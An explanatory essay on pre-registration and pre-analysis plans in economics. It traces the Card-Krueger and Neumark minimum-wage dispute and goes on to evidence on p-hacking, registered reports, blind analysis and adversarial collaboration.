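In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania stayed at $4.25. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border before and after the increase. Average employment per restaurant rose slightly in New Jersey and fell in Pennsylvania. If employment in New Jersey would otherwise have changed as it did in Pennsylvania, the higher wage added nearly three full-time jobs per restaurant. *Krueger and the Minimum Wage*, published by CEPR, a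 think tank that sides with Card and Krueger, quotes their conclusion that there was "no indication that the rise in the minimum wage reduced employment".

Neumark and William Wascher checked Card and Krueger's finding against payroll records and found that employment fell in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. Richard Berman, a lobbyist for the fast-food industry, had assembled the first of these records. The Economic Policy Institute (1996), which favours minimum wages, objected to the small sample and to the use of data from a group with a stake in the outcome. In their reply, *Minimum Wages and Employment* (2000), Card and Krueger defended their conclusion and added government payroll records, which again showed little or no effect.

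Neumark collected the elasticities that each camp had published. Positive values mean that employment rose with the minimum wage.

| Evidence | Card, Krueger and colleagues | Neumark and Wascher |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 0.61 to 0.69 | -0.1 to -0.3 |
| Teenagers in American states, 1973-1989 | 0.37 | 0 to -0.2 |

In the second row, both teams used the same dataset. Neumark called such patterns "author effects" and didn't exempt himself. In a 1992 paper, he and Wascher had included the previous year's minimum wage as well as the current one, which made the estimated job losses larger. He had no reason to think anyone was manipulating results on purpose. But some relationships appear in a dataset by chance, and he thought researchers were more likely to notice and keep the ones that matched their priors.

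### What Neumark committed to

The journal *Industrial Relations* invited economists from both sides of the minimum-wage debate to write a design for data that were not yet public, have referees review it, and only then run the analysis. Its editor, David Levine, thought this would avoid "unconscious and conscious biases of the authors, editors and referees", a remark quoted in *Minimum wage impacts from a pre-specified research design* (2005), a Canadian study that reused Neumark's design.

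The federal minimum wage rose from $4.25 to $4.75 in October 1996 and to $5.15 in September 1997. The Census Bureau told Neumark that it would release its October 1996 household survey at the end of May 1997, so he submitted his design before then. He revised it in response to the referees before downloading any of the data. The design specified:

- the data, which were the surveys for October to December of 1995 to 1998, averaged by state
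- the outcome, which was the share of each group that had a job
- the groups, which were teenagers, everyone aged 16 to 24, and those in that age range who had left school with at most a high school education
- two measures of the minimum wage, one from Neumark's earlier work and one from Card's
- the comparison, which allowed for lasting differences between states and for changes common to all states in a given year
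- the timing, with effects in the same year and a year later

A full pre-analysis plan covers decisions like these, along with how to clean the data and which test is the main one. Without it, a researcher can run many tests and report the best. At the usual 5 per cent level, a single test has a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect where none exists. With 20 independent tests and no true effect, the chance of at least one false positive is

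1 - 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64 per cent.

A researcher who names one main test in advance keeps the chance of a false positive at 5 per cent. Listing all 20 tests in the plan leaves the chance of at least one false positive at 64 per cent, but lets readers correct for the number of tests. If they accept only p-values below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

### The results

The table gives Neumark's estimates with the measure from his earlier work. The ranges are calculated from his p-values.

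| Group | Elasticity | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All teenagers (16-19) | 0.06 | -0.46 to 0.59 |
| Everyone aged 16-24 | -0.15 | -0.43 to 0.14 |
| Aged 16-24, out of school, at most high school education | -0.31 | -0.69 to 0.08 |
| Aged 20-24, out of school, at most high school education | -0.14 | -0.54 to 0.26 |

Every range includes zero. In the third row, the effect a year after the increase was negative and significant on its own, but it shrank a good deal when Neumark used only the part of the survey that records wages. The clearest losses were among people aged 16 to 24 who had dropped out of school. A minimum wage increase that affected another tenth of these workers reduced their employment by about 4 per cent.

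Neumark's main tables contain 20 tests of the total effect. Two are significant at the 5 per cent level, both for this least educated group, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.005. Neither is below 0.0025, the threshold after correcting for 20 tests, though that correction is too strict for tests that overlap this much. The design also gave Neumark some discretion over whether to examine this group, since he had written only that he would "consider looking at" it. He concluded that the evidence pointed to job losses among less-skilled young people but was often too imprecise to rule out much else.

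The estimates were imprecise because the method required Neumark to discard all the data that anyone had already analysed, and in the four years of data that remained, most states followed the federal minimum. If the true elasticity for teenagers were -0.15, a study this imprecise would find a significant effect only about 9 per cent of the time.

### Did either side move?

Neumark had correctly predicted that the study wouldn't settle the debate, partly because other prominent researchers had declined to take part. Neumark, Salas and Wascher (2014) reaffirmed that minimum wages cost jobs, with an elasticity for teenagers near -0.15. Card and Krueger continued to think that later research had confirmed their view of modest increases. In a 2022 set of slides, *What Can We Conclude from the Evidence on Minimum Wages and Employment?*, Neumark wrote that economists still hadn't answered the question.

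A later plan produced more informative results. In January 2017, Jeffrey Clemens and Michael Strain published an analysis of recent state minimum-wage increases and committed to specifications for analysing data up to 2019. They call their plan "partially pre-committed" because they had already explored the data up to 2015. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes* (2024), they estimated that large increases reduced employment among people with little experience and education by just over 2.5 percentage points. The effects of small increases averaged close to zero.

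Each camp can find support in that result. It resembles the invented town, where two models disagreed about a modest minimum wage but agreed that a very high one would reduce employment. Clemens and Strain planned the comparison between large and small increases in advance, so they did not find it by searching through subgroups. They also reported one summary that followed the original plan strictly and another that used the flexibility it allowed, and the two were very similar.

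### Registration with and without a plan

Many economists now register their experiments, but the American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information and makes a pre-analysis plan optional. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this to separate the effect of registration from that of a plan. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021.

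They looked for *p-hacking*, which means adjusting or selecting analyses until a result becomes significant, and *publication bias*, which means that significant results are more likely to be published. To look for p-hacking, they compared the number of results just above the 5 per cent threshold with the number just below it, because chance alone is unlikely to make results bunch on the significant side.

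Registration by itself made almost no difference. Among results close to the threshold, those from registered trials were about 2 percentage points less likely to be significant, well within chance error. Among registered trials, having a plan lowered the share of these results that were significant by about 10 points. The next table shows the estimates of publication bias.

| Type of trial | Articles | How much likelier a significant result is to be published |
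|---|---|---|
| Not registered in advance | 231 | 1.67 times |
| Registered in advance | 83 | 1.65 times |
| Registered without a plan | 39 | 2.09 times |
| Registered with a plan | 44 | 1.38 times |

This is the best evidence in economics that plans help, but it is weaker than the table suggests. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference in p-hacking between trials with plans and unregistered trials. The gap between registered trials with and without plans may therefore exist partly because those without plans are unusually bad. Careful researchers may also be more willing to write plans, in which case requiring everyone to write one would achieve less. The benefit of a plan disappeared at the 10 per cent threshold. Brodeur and colleagues hadn't included the comparison between trials with and without plans in their own pre-analysis plan, and they label it exploratory.

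### Whether researchers follow their plans

A plan restricts researchers only if they follow it or their readers check whether they did. In the registered trials that Brodeur studied, about a third of the estimates concerned outcomes that the registration didn't mention. Some registrations were so vague that almost anything would have complied. For example, researchers promised to measure "health outcomes".

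*RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies from several fields and concludes that departures from registrations are common and often undisclosed. Reviewers seldom catch them. In one survey of reviewers for medical journals, only 34 per cent had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. Experimental economists report doing better. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 519 of them, and 70 per cent said they checked registrations at least some of the time when reviewing. Most also thought researchers should be free to depart from a plan if they document and explain the change. That seems sensible, since sticking to a flawed plan would spoil the analysis.

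*Psychological Science* has stopped awarding badges to pre-registered papers, largely because of growing evidence that authors inconsistently report departures from their registered plans, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*. Cummins and colleagues offer a tool for detecting these departures. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The software finds the relevant passages in the registration and the paper, and a language model checks whether they agree. The user sees the passages alongside the result, so the model's mistakes are easy to spot. Evaluation of the tool is still under way.

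Researchers also leave results unpublished, and the American registry made it possible to count the missing ones. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) followed more than 5,000 hypotheses from 318 studies registered there. After eight to nine years, only 42 per cent had public results. About two-thirds of those results were null (not statistically significant), so Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues doubt that economists mainly hide null findings.

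Registered Reports deal with both problems more firmly. *A practical guide to Registered Reports for economists* (Arpinon and Espinosa, 2025) describes a format in which researchers submit a written plan of the study before running it. The journal then decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, much as *Industrial Relations* did with Neumark. In a 2021 comparison of psychology papers, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44 per cent of Registered Reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. The gap is large, though some of it may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier hypotheses.

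### Priors inside the plan

A pre-analysis plan stops researchers from making choices after they see the results, but the beliefs they hold when they write it can still shape the design. Neumark included a delayed effect because his earlier work with Wascher had found one, and he knew that including it tended to increase the estimated job losses. He chose the less-educated group because he expected larger losses there. Both decisions reflected his priors, though he openly gave good reasons for them.

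To compare states, Neumark also assumed that, apart from the differences he controlled for, youth employment would have moved in parallel across them if minimum wages hadn't changed. Equitable Growth's *Credible research designs for minimum wage studies*, by an economist from the opposing camp, argues that states which raise their minimum wages tend to have different employment trends even without the increase. An economist who took that view would have registered a different comparison.

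Suppose that one design tends to give an elasticity of -0.15 and the other 0. If each camp registers and follows its preferred design, their estimates will still differ by 0.15 on average. More data will only make each camp more confident in its own estimate. A single plan could include both designs, like a small multiverse analysis agreed in advance, but whoever writes it must be willing to include the other side's design.

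How much a plan helps therefore depends on what its author already knows. The two groups of AI agents in the immigration experiment started with nearly the same average estimates, so a plan written at that point would have removed most of their disagreement. Economists who have worked on minimum wages for years, by contrast, already know which choices tend to give which answers.

A plan is even weaker when the data are already public. Neumark could show that he hadn't seen his data, because the government hadn't released them. A researcher who registers an analysis of a survey published ten years ago can't prove that they didn't run it first. Even if they didn't, they may remember the main results from other people's papers. Since January 2026 the Econometric Society has required authors to pre-register the experiments they submit to its journals. A similar rule for research on existing data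 would be much harder to enforce.

### Can anyone pre-register a model?

A simulation model may involve no new data. Anyone can run a climate-economy model such as DICE in private, see what a discount rate of 1.4 per cent does to the social cost of carbon, and then register 1.4 per cent as the planned value. Even a modeller who hasn't run the model first knows that a lower rate will give a higher cost. Registration would stop them from changing the rate later, but the dispute is over which rate to choose.

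The idea works better for models that make testable predictions. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, adapted pre-registration to machine learning, where modellers hold back some data to test how well a model predicts. The test is fair only if the modeller doesn't keep adjusting the model after seeing the score. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a trial with six participants. The researchers had to remind several of them to be specific about how they would measure success and transform the data. When asked what they would have done if the test score had been disappointing, half described steps that could have made the final score misleading if left unreported, such as retuning the model and testing it again on the same data. Six people are too few to show how common this is,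 but their answers show what a plan would need to rule out.

Michael Lee and colleagues (2019) encouraged cognitive scientists to pre-register how they develop, fit and evaluate models. MacEachern and Van Zandt (2019) replied in *Preregistration of Modeling Exercises May Not Be Useful* that building a model is subjective and exploratory, and that a good modeller looks at the data, notices that something doesn't fit and changes the model. They worried that pre-registration would discourage this, and that applying a ready-made model without exploring the data is as serious a mistake as fitting noise. They thought requiring researchers to publish their raw data and code would achieve most of what Lee and colleagues wanted.

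*Don't Interfere with my Art*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, accepts that pre-registration may be less useful while scientists are still guessing. It warns that people will mistake the guesses for strong evidence. The history of the bank debt model supports this worry, since its readers turned a theoretical exercise into a recommendation. Published code wouldn't have prevented that, and it wouldn't reveal how many other versions a modeller had tried.

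The two positions are compatible if modellers separate building from testing. They can explore freely, then fix the model and register predictions that later data could contradict. World3's modellers, for example, could register the year they expect industrial output to peak.

### Hiding the result

*Blind analysis* lets researchers explore the data without seeing the result. Someone alters the data, for example by shuffling a key variable or adding a secret number to every measurement. The analysts settle their method on the altered version, and only then see the real result. Physicists have done this for decades. Unlike a researcher who commits to a plan before seeing any data, a blind analyst can find and deal with a broken variable or an odd distribution, without knowing which way the fix will move the result.

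Alexandra Sarafoglou, Suzanne Hoogeveen and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers compared pre-registration with blinding in a study published in 2023. In a many-analyst project, 120 teams tested whether religious people report greater wellbeing. The teams were randomly assigned, 61 to pre-register their analysis and 59 to develop it on altered data. The blinded teams departed from their planned analysis less often, and in fewer respects when they did. They took about as long as the others, although the researchers had expected blinding to save time.

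Blinding depends on analysts not knowing how their choices affect the answer, so, like a plan fixed in advance, it is weaker when they already know the data. It also does little for a simple model. A colleague could hide the social cost of carbon until the modeller had chosen a damage function, but the modeller would still know that a steeper function produces a higher cost.

### Agreeing on a test with an opponent

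In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a test together and commit to it before they see the result. This is the only one of these methods that directly addresses the influence of priors on the design, because each side can reject a choice that favours the other.

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, using people's reports on their phones, found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed to work together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral arbiter. They suspected that each finding might be true of different people, and agreed to look for a group of unhappy people whose mood stopped improving above some income.

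They found this group in Killingsworth's data. Among roughly the least happy fifth, happiness levelled off at around $100,000, while for most other people it continued to rise. Most fairly happy people gave the same answers to the older survey's questions, so it could detect changes in unhappiness but not much else. In their joint 2023 paper, both sides accepted that they had been partly wrong. Each had published a respectable analysis alone, but neither asked why the results differed until they worked with an opponent.

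The minimum-wage dispute may have needed the same treatment, since the effects of large and small increases seem to differ. But an adversarial collaboration needs both sides to take part, and *Industrial Relations* couldn't persuade Neumark's main opponents to do so. Opponents can also share an assumption that neither questions, and agreeing on how to test for job losses won't resolve their disagreement about how many lost jobs a higher wage is worth.
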